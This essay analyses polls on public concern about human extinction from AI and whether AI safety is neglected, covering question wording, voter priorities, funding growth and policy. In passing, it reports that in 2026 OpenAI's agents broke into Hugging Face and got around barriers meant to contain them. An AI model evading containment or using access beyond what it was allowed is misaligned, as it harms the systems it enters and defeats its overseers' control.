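Concern in YouGov's series fell and then partly recovered. It was 46% in April 2023, though that figure may be a little high because people had just answered a question about pausing AI development. By late 2024 it was 36%, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) reported a rise after March 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *Public Opinion & Awareness*, a compilation of polls, lists an increase from 37% to 43% by June. In early 2026, 41% told YouGov that they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but that wording also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

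Poll respondents can say they are "concerned" about AI without worrying about it often. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI. Only 28% worried a fair amount or more, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. In the same month, 46% told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Many of them must have meant that extinction would be terrible or was possible, rather than that they often thought about it.

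### Likelihood, agreement and unprompted mention

The share of people who think extinction is likely depends partly on the deadline. In the Rethink Priorities poll, it more than doubled when the period was extended from 10 years to 50. YouGov set no deadline and got 44%, but its answer labels also differed. Someone with a vague sense that extinction could happen might choose "somewhat likely" in the YouGov poll but "slightly likely" in the Rethink Priorities poll, and so not be counted in the latter's 22%.

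Surveys that ask for a number get a different result. In earlier American research that Rethink Priorities describes, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. A large group thought the danger negligible, while half of the sample put the chance at about 15% or higher. A writer could therefore cite this research to report either that Americans typically dismiss the risk or that they typically put it at about one in seven.

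AI ranks low when people have to choose a single cause of extinction. Rethink Priorities found that 42% chose nuclear war, and that AI also came behind climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic. The question doesn't measure how likely people think extinction from AI is, since someone who chose nuclear war could put its likelihood at 25% and AI's at 20%.

Unprompted mention is the hardest to measure. Longterm Wiki reports that 12.3% of Americans named AI in April 2023 when asked what could cause human extinction, up from 6.9% in December 2022. In a sample of 300, that is about 37 people. The compilation credits Rethink Priorities, but the date and sample size match a different study that it cites elsewhere, so the attribution may be wrong. The question also mentioned extinction, so people had to supply only the cause. Fewer would probably mention extinction if asked simply what worried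 them about AI.

Agree-or-disagree statements tend to produce high figures because some respondents agree with whatever they read. In the AIMS survey, 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems. These add up to 105.1%, so at least 5% of respondents agreed with both, and possibly many more. The two beliefs don't strictly contradict each other, since a government could use an AI system it controls to start a war, but probably few respondents had that in mind.

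Anthis and colleagues tried to check for this problem by asking about a six-month pause in AI development with its supporters' arguments, and then again from the critics' point of view. Support was 69.1% in the first version and 65.9% in the second. Their description doesn't make clear whether the second figure is support for the pause, which would mean opinion was stable, or support for the critics' position, which would mean many people agreed with both sides.

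### Belief without priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, and the magazine's headline says that these voters "don't care".

The 25% figure follows almost entirely from the other two, so it is little evidence that these voters are an unusual group. Since 27% of voters believed in extinction and only 6% ranked AI highly, at least 21% must have believed in extinction without ranking AI highly. If the two answers were unrelated, 1.6% of voters (27% of 6%) would have given both, and 25.4% would have held only the belief.

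More surprisingly, the two answers show no visible link. If 27% think extinction likely and 25% think so without ranking AI, then about 2% think so and do rank it. That is about 7% of the believers, compared with about 5% of everybody else (4 of the remaining 73 percentage points). Because of rounding, the figure for believers could be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, about nine in ten people who said AI would probably end humanity named two other issues as more important.

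Some of the gap between belief and priority comes from how the questions are asked. Respondents can say that extinction is likely without giving anything up, but to name AI as one of two priority issues they have to leave out another, such as inflation or healthcare. When they don't have to choose between issues, many also call AI a priority. In the AIMS survey, 72.4% agreed that the safety of AI was one of the most important issues in the world, a larger share than agreed that extinction was likely. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems mattered more, particularly climate change.

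When people have to choose, few pick AI, whether the question is about belief or priority. In one poll, 4% named it as the most likely cause of extinction, and in another, 6% named it as a top issue. The polls are three years apart and cover different populations, so the similarity is only suggestive. Still, much of the gap between "half of Americans expect extinction" and "hardly anyone votes on it" comes from differences in question format.

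### Why someone might believe it and rank it low

The question format doesn't explain everything, because someone who literally expected humanity to die out would seem to have a strong reason to rank AI first.

Some of the voters who reported this belief may have agreed with the pollster out of habit. If a third of them did, about 18% of voters would still hold the belief. A pollster could measure this effect by asking half of the sample whether extinction is likely and the other half whether survival is likely.

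Another possibility is that voters think AI will kill everyone and that no election can prevent it. Rethink Priorities found that everyday worry correlated more strongly with expecting AI to do net harm than with expecting extinction, and suggested that people may feel more able to do something about dangers like losing a job. But people who expected extinction within 50 years were also more likely to support a pause in AI research, which fatalists would have little reason to do.

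Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs favor remoteness as the explanation, arguing that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affect their own lives. The same poll gives them some support, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain and Yank-Jacobs describe as the two most exposed to AI. However, manufacturing was associated with job losses long before AI, which could explain the result for that industry.

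Many people seem to expect very powerful machines soon and a catastrophe later, if at all, so the risk can't seem remote simply because they expect the technology to arrive late. The median respondent in the AIMS survey, excluding those who said "never", expected superintelligence within five years. Yet only 9% of the Rethink Priorities sample thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely.

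The unfamiliar politics of AI probably also keeps people from listing it as a voting issue, because they may not see how their vote would affect it. A voter who worries about abortion knows which party to vote for. In an NBC News poll that The Greek Courier (2026) reprinted in March, 33% said neither party was good at dealing with AI and 24% said the two were about the same, so at most 43% preferred one of them. The share choosing a party was smaller for AI than for any other issue in the poll.

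Finally, some answers may be insincere or barely considered. A person who dislikes AI may say it will end humanity just to express that dislike, and volunteer panels attract some people who answer carelessly. To reduce dishonesty, Rethink Priorities also asked people how many other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely, assuming that people would attribute to others a view they didn't want to admit. The median guess was 13% and the mean was 18%, while 9% said they held this view themselves. If anything, this suggests that people understated their fear, although they may just have been bad at guessing.

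The evidence best fits the explanation that many people hold this belief loosely. They appear sincere, since those who hold the belief also tend to support a pause. But they may never have considered the question until a pollster raised it, and Rethink Priorities warns that its questions may have elicited "pseudo-opinions". People who form an answer in ten seconds have had no chance to let it change what they want from a government. A pollster could test this by asking the same people again a month later, since loosely held beliefs should change more often.

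### Rating dangers one at a time

People also fail to rate the larger danger higher when they don't have to choose between dangers. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans about 13 problems. Each respondent saw five of the problems, picked at random, and estimated how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years. Respondents also rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage each problem carefully, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very).

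Every problem averaged between 2 and 3. Familiar worries such as data privacy scored above a middle group that included "value alignment", the problem that AI systems might make decisions against their users' values, "such as physically harming people". "Critical AI systems failures" scored lower, although the description involved an accident with military or infrastructure systems that killed at least a tenth of humanity.

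Zhang and Dafoe conclude that respondents weighted importance by probability and rated the catastrophe lower because they thought it less likely. But respondents can't have literally multiplied deaths by probability, because that would have put the catastrophe far ahead. It would have killed a tenth of humanity, then about 760 million people, and respondents thought it only about 5 percentage points less likely than problems like misalignment.

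The scale offers a simpler explanation. Someone who gives misalignment a 3, the highest score, cannot rate a catastrophe any higher, and because each person saw only five problems, most never compared the two. Ratings depended more on who was answering than on which danger they were rating. Of Americans older than 73, 85% considered each problem very important, compared with 40% of those under 38.

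### Voters and experts

People do recognise the difference in scale when researchers separate likelihood from damage. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 scenarios, from biased software to the collapse of civilisation. Both groups judged existential scenarios much less likely than economic or ethical ones, and more damaging. (In the experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, by contrast, people rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally.)

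Voters rated the 18 dangers as more likely and more damaging than experts did, and the gap was wider for damage. They also thought existential scenarios were more likely, and preferred slower development. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist. The experts had published at leading machine-learning conferences, so many had careers that depended on the technology, but they also knew more about it. Only 1.5% of the 8,000 experts the researchers emailed took part.

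Voters who thought a financial meltdown was likely also tended to think catastrophe was likely, whereas experts treated the two as more separate. Some voters' answers about extinction may therefore partly reflect a general view of how badly things are going, which may help explain The Argument's result.

### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people, out of roughly 180 present, who responded both before and after the event.

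The question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, a larger shift because the answer categories were 20 points wide. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer. Among the 15 who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it.

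The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, so its views beforehand are weak evidence of what other people think. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Some attendees may also have raised their estimates out of politeness to Soares, and the two people who measured the event's effect had also organized it.

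Kestin and Soares compare their audience with the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey, whose median estimate was 5%. That survey is controversial, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how it framed the question. The Harvard version asked respondents to assume unimpeded development, which probably pushed answers up.

The Harvard results show that people can want action on extinction risk without expecting extinction. Before the talk, 43% of the audience put the risk below 40%, yet nearly everyone agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. After the talk, the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Nobody asked them to rank extinction against healthcare or rent, so the experiment can't show whether an hour-long talk would move AI into anyone's top two issues.

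### AI as an issue in the 2026 midterms

Polls from the months before the American midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that AI was a minor but growing issue. The Argument's 6% is one sign. Another is that the polling firm Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues that spring. Gizmodo reports that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue, though low-ranked issues have more room to rise.

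These rankings may understate AI's influence on votes. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, in which an already rigged system uses new technology against them. It found that 79% worried the government had no plan for the displacement of entire industries. A voter who fears that software will take her job may tell a pollster that her top issue is the economy. Such answers would hide some of the concern about jobs but probably little of the concern about extinction, which fits no obvious heading on a pollster's list other than AI.

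Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on the NBC News survey, called the issue of AI "up for grabs". The most hostile groups were voters aged 18 to 34 and women under 50, among whom unfavourable views of AI exceeded favourable ones by 44 and 41 points respectively. Men over 50 were slightly favourable. Attacking AI could therefore win a candidate some voters and lose others, even if the candidate never mentioned extinction.

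Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court had overturned it. By this reasoning, the 6% could grow quickly after a crisis. But abortion had been a party issue for decades, so angry voters knew at once whom to punish. The Argument finished its poll about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it is a useful baseline for later polls that ask the same questions. Neither it nor the other pre-election polls can show how much AI mattered to people when they voted in November.

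## Whether AI safety is neglected in public opinion

The claim that AI safety is neglected comes mostly from effective altruists, who call a problem neglected when few people and little money go into it relative to its size. They expect an extra person or dollar to achieve more on such a problem. Public opinion isn't part of this definition, but it can still matter if worried voters bring in resources or make existing work more effective.

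### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, compares problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability, and also considers how well a problem suits the reader, in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Many effective altruists say "importance" for scale and "tractability" for solvability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the formulas:

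importance = good done / % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra dollar. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million a year, but only a 1% increase for one that spends $100 million.

People who use the framework usually assume diminishing returns, since researchers tend to do the easiest and most useful work first. In the common logarithmic version, every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. 80,000 Hours redefined solvability in 2017 as the share that a doubling would solve. In its profile of AI risk that year, Robert Wiblin put that share at around 1% of the existing risk. The table uses his figure in the first two rows and invented figures in the rest.

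| Yearly spending | Share of the problem that a doubling solves | Share that an extra $1 million solves |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | 0.14% |
| $100 million | 1% | 0.014% |
| $100 million, some public support | 3% | 0.043% |
| $100 million, strong public support | 10% | 0.14% |

When funding for a problem grows tenfold, an extra dollar achieves about a tenth as much. Public support could offset that drop if it made progress ten times easier. For example, a group might spend $1 million drafting a law that requires safety tests. The money achieves nothing if no legislator will sponsor the bill, but the bill could become law within a year if lawmakers already want it.

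Public support probably helps technical research much less than legal work, since voters' concern doesn't make it easier to work out what a neural network is doing. If an extra dollar has fallen to a tenth of its original value and is split evenly between law and research, support that makes only the legal work ten times more productive brings the dollar back to about 55% of its original value. Public concern can also lower the value of a private donor's extra dollar if voters persuade a government to fund safety research, because the field then has more resources.

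*Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight, because returns diminish faster in some areas than in others, and some work does little good until every part of it is done. A treaty on advanced AI might be like this. If it needs five countries to agree, a campaign that wins over four may have achieved almost nothing, and the money that wins over the fifth is worth more than all the money spent before it.

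A large problem can also be neglected even if it receives more money than most others. In the forum discussion *Is AI safety still neglected*, one commenter supposes that AI safety is ten times as large a problem as biological risk. With logarithmic returns, it should then get ten times the resources. People who disagree about the size of the danger will therefore disagree about whether it is neglected, even if they accept the same staff and funding figures.

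### The original claim

Wiblin estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe, and that spending on this work would reach $9 million that year. People spent more than 100 times as much on speeding up AI and 26,000 times as much on biomedical research. He gave the problem 8 points out of 12 for neglectedness based on its funding, so public opinion did not affect the score.

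The claim about the public came from people's own impressions. *Is AI safety still neglected* asked whether the problem had gone from "very neglected" to "somewhat neglected". Its writer had formed their basic ideas around 2015, when the media presented AI as a fight against killer robots, and had since heard about bias, software that optimises for advertising clicks, and armed drones. One reply said that the average person still understood little about AI safety and that many people thought AI could never be a threat because it only does what someone has programmed it to do. Another estimated that fewer than 200 people were thinking about the problem full-time.

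The AI safety field neglected public opinion partly by choice. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) says organisations did little focused outreach, largely because they were afraid of framing the issue unhelpfully. It suggested that they might do more over the next year or two. Wiblin listed publicising the cause as only an indirect way to help. So when effective altruists complained in those years that the public pictured robots, they had made little attempt to change that picture.

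### Staff and funding

The latest broad count of funding is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists the main donors and was last updated on 1 November. Its entries total about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. For staff, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives a 2022 estimate of 300 people, cites a 2025 count of 1,100, and says the true number is now probably a few thousand. Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) estimated 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. The 2020 spending figure in the table comes from *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile.

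| Year | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | |
| 2017 | $9 million to $10.5 million (forecasts) | Fewer than 100 |
| 2020 | About $50 million | |
| 2022 | | About 300 |
| 2023 | | About 400 |
| 2025 | About $566 million | 1,100 |
| 2026 | About $1.85 billion (expected) | A few thousand |

The rows don't measure quite the same things. The figures for 2014 to 2017 are estimates of what organisations, including companies, spent, while Manifund counts grants by philanthropists. The largest item is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, with $409 million in 2025 and $1 billion expected in 2026. Those amounts also cover other catastrophic risks, and its main AI fund lists $324 million for 2025. Some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another.

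The staff counts have errors in both directions. The count of 1,100 covered only organisations that call their work AI safety, so it missed university researchers who do similar work under another name. It also included organisations where only some of the staff work on advanced AI.

Even with generous allowances for error, funding grew enormously, reaching about 57 times its 2017 level in 2025. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar in 2025 was worth about 1/57 as much as in 2017, other things being equal. For easier progress to offset that decline, doubling resources would have to solve 57% of the problem instead of 1%. For 2026 the figure would be 185%, which is impossible. If Wiblin's 1% was roughly right, public support can't have kept an extra dollar as valuable as it was in 2017.

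But his estimate also implies that very little of the problem has been solved. The increase from $10 million to $566 million is just under six doublings, which would have removed about 6% of the risk. A donor who cares about the value of the next dollar could reasonably call the problem much less neglected than in 2017, while someone concerned with the remaining danger could call it nearly as neglected as ever.

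The number of people in the field rose at least elevenfold between 2017 and 2025, but funding grew faster, so an extra researcher lost less value than an extra dollar. Wiblin already saw a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers in 2017. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, says the field may face a funding shock and asks how much new money it could use well. Coefficient Giving is advertising for founders to start new safety organisations, with up to $200 million or more for those that grow large. However, a smaller fund connected to Manifund could support only 33 of 581 applications with its $1 million. Either many applications were weak or money was still scarce for small projects.

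Safety staff are also a small share of employees at the companies that build AI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, writes that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on "a single transatlantic flight". Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, reports that she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The figure depends heavily on job descriptions, because an engineer who fixes a security hole may not have "safety" in her title.

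### Five things that may be neglected

People who argue about whether AI safety is neglected often mean different things by "neglected", and in 2026 it is neglected in some of these senses but not in others.

| What may be neglected | Evidence by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Awareness that advanced AI might be catastrophic | 33% of Americans see a high risk of human extinction from AI |
| Correct understanding of how that could happen | No good measure; films still supply many of the images |
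| Priority among voters | 6% of American voters put AI among their top two issues |
| Money and researchers | Roughly $1.85 billion in expected grants; a few thousand people |
| Law | Some duties for the largest developers in California and the EU; no general federal requirement in the US to test the most capable models |

Understanding is the hardest of the five to assess. A person can understand Bostrom's argument about out-of-control machines without believing its conclusion. Surveys mostly ask how likely or worrying a danger is, so someone who pictures Skynet and someone who has read Bostrom can give the same answer.

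The law has changed more than voters' priorities have. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code that helps companies comply lists loss of control as one of these risks. Probably few European voters could describe this rule, so lawmakers can address a danger that gets little public attention.

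### Whether public concern has ended the neglect

Worry about extinction from AI is common, researchers and executives have warned about it publicly, and the field has far more money than it had in 2015. The forum post *Reflections on EA & EAG following EAG London (2024)*, written after a conference, said that AI safety was clearly no longer neglected within effective altruism, and possibly not outside it. A commenter objected that conference attendance can't establish this without an independent judgement of how much attention the problem should get.

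Carl Shulman proposed a more practical test in a June 2023 forum discussion, *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?* (AIS is AI safety). His test was whether media attention would lead to action, with more than a few hundred people working on the problem. By the counts above, the field has passed. Others in the discussion used a much stricter benchmark, the worldwide effort against climate change, and AI safety is nowhere near it. According to 80,000 Hours, the Nature Conservancy, one of many environmental organisations, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

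But public concern probably didn't cause most of the growth in funding. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 total, mostly from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who had supported this work for years. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI, is expected to give the second-largest amount in 2026, about $250 million. The boom in AI companies has made several of these donors richer, which explains their extra giving at least as well as public concern does.

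Some newer commitments fit the idea that public alarm attracts money. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, and the AI training company Mercor offered $5 million. In October, the chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million. But the donors may have planned these commitments before July, or they may have been responding to the news itself rather than to public alarm.

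The most serious problem for the claim is that frightening events don't always produce lasting work. *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected* draws a comparison with Covid-19. Nearly everybody on Earth experienced a pandemic, yet Congress turned down the Biden administration's proposal for pandemic prevention because it seemed a low priority, and engineered pandemics stayed largely out of public debate. Since pandemics remained neglected even after a disease killed millions, polls showing that people are somewhat worried about AI are unlikely to change how much attention AI safety gets.

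### Whether concern went to other dangers

Another view is that the public has started worrying about AI's effects on jobs, electricity bills, privacy and children, but still neglects loss of control. Two studies support this view. Existential risk was rare in the 27-country news study and came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' test of campaign messages.

Campaigners and donors have adjusted to what people care about. According to Manifund, the Future of Life Institute's fund for video creators now prioritises the race to replace human workers and growing harms from advanced systems, as well as loss of control. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience covers biological threats, cyberattacks, model safety and AI's effect on young people. It has not published a list of grants, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money will go to work on loss of control.

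American policy offers better evidence. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. The order also asked for a proposed federal law that would override such laws, with exemptions for rules on child safety and some rules on data centres, but not for laws about catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53. The exempted rules address dangers that had local campaigns and identifiable victims, although officials may have had other reasons for choosing them.

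Still, loss of control can get more attention than it did in 2015 even if it is a small share of public concern. About eight in ten American adults told pollsters in September 2026 that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority. The funding counts also suggest that work on catastrophic risk grew while bias and chatbots were becoming prominent. Loss of control therefore seems to be neglected mainly in voters' priorities and in law. It is harder to argue that attention to other dangers caused this neglect, because voters might have ranked extinction just as low if they had never heard of biased software.

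### Whether bias and social media taught the right lesson

A more hopeful view is that people learned the idea behind the older worry from the newer framings. Amazon's hiring software marked down women's CVs although no engineer had told it to, which should be hard to explain for somebody who thinks AI does only what programmers tell it. YouTube's pursuit of watch time illustrates Stuart Russell's point that software can do harm by following a badly chosen objective.

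Social media is probably a better introduction to loss of control than *The Terminator*, because most people have used a feed that kept them scrolling for longer than they wanted. A teacher can start with watch time and get to Bostrom's paperclip maximizer in two or three steps.

But there is hardly any evidence that the public took those steps. People who read about Amazon's software may have learned that bad data produces bad results, and those who read the Facebook Files may have concluded that the company was greedy. Both lessons are reasonable, but neither implies that people could lose control of a machine. Surveys also suggest that many people didn't think of recommenders as AI, which would make it harder for them to apply lessons about recommenders to AI in general.

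The examples also leave out half of the argument about loss of control, which is that a very capable system might stop companies from fixing such problems. Facebook changed its formula when it wanted to, and Amazon shut its project down, so a reader could sensibly conclude that companies will notice problems and fix them. The agent incidents of 2026 come closer to showing this risk, because the agents got around barriers meant to contain them, but OpenAI could still stop them.

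A researcher could test this idea fairly cheaply. One group would read about YouTube's switch to watch time, a second about a robot uprising and a third about something unrelated. A month later, everyone would explain in their own words how a very capable AI system might cause harm. Coders who didn't know which group each person was in would check the explanations for mentions of a badly chosen goal and of resistance to correction. If the YouTube group mentioned a badly chosen goal more often than the other groups did, but not resistance to correction, readers would have learned only part of the argument from the newer framings.

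### Whether opinion moves policy

Public opinion affects policy more when people care about the issue. *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (Burstein, 2003) reviewed earlier research and concluded that opinion usually has some influence, and more influence on salient issues. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared opinion with law on 39 policies across the American states. State policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, and it followed opinion more closely on salient issues. Pollsters tend to ask about subjects already in the news, so this kind of research may overstate the influence of opinion on obscure ones.

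When voters aren't paying attention, organised interests have more room to shape policy. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan and found that managers usually got what they wanted as long as the subject stayed out of the news. The AI industry has prepared for a more public fight. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation.

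California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though polls by its supporters had found large majorities for it. The veto carried little political risk if hardly anyone would vote on the issue. The polls may also have been a poor guide to what voters wanted, because a survey for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it differently and found more opposition than support. Most people haven't thought about the subject, so each side can get a favorable result by choosing how to describe the bill.

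A law can pass even when few voters consider its subject a priority. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, a law against sexual deepfakes, by 409 votes to 2, although few Americans would have named deepfakes as a top voting issue. The victims of deepfakes were sympathetic, and the big technology companies did not organise against the bill. A law that forces AI companies to delay a profitable model would face much stronger opposition, so it would probably need more voters who care about the issue.

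Politicians may also respond to a concern before it becomes salient to voters. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators consider how inattentive voters might react if an opponent later told them about a vote. This could help explain why the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. AI was a minor issue for voters, but a senator could easily imagine an advertisement saying that he had left children unprotected from chatbots. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort to remove the ban, talked mainly about children and about musicians whose voices AI can copy. Removing the ban also helped people worried about catastrophic risk, because states kept the power to pass laws about it.

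### Whether shallow concern makes poor policy

Some people who want stricter rules are nervous about public alarm. Wiblin warned in 2017 that it is easy to do more harm than good in AI policy, for instance by spreading the idea that advanced AI gives a country an advantage over its rivals. People who hear that AI is immensely powerful may want their own country to build it first. Funders still have related worries. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs Jaan Tallinn's grant programme, doesn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI.

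*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, 1999) argues that a vivid story makes a danger seem more likely, people repeat it partly because others do, and politicians then pass a law that responds more to the story than to the size of the danger. One of its main examples is the panic over chemical waste at Love Canal, in New York State, which helped produce an expensive federal clean-up law in 1980. This account fits intense alarm best, since mild concern seems more likely to lead to a law that looks reassuring but changes little.

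Suppose lawmakers notice that eight in ten adults want AI to stay under human control, and require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes. If an office's agents take 5,000 actions a day, one employee working eight hours has less than six seconds to review each. She will approve nearly all of them without reading them. Voters would get what they told the pollster they wanted, and most would have no reason to look into it again.

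The public's limited understanding of AI is a reason to worry about who drafts the laws, but not a good reason to exclude the public from the subject. Voters don't write the details of aviation or drug safety rules either. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics and other experts to study the most capable models, and SB 53 drew on their report. Public concern gave legislators a reason to return to the subject, and people who understood the technology helped decide what the law should require. If safety groups had waited until most Californians could explain how a model might escape control, they would probably still be waiting, and the companies would have kept lobbying in the meantime.
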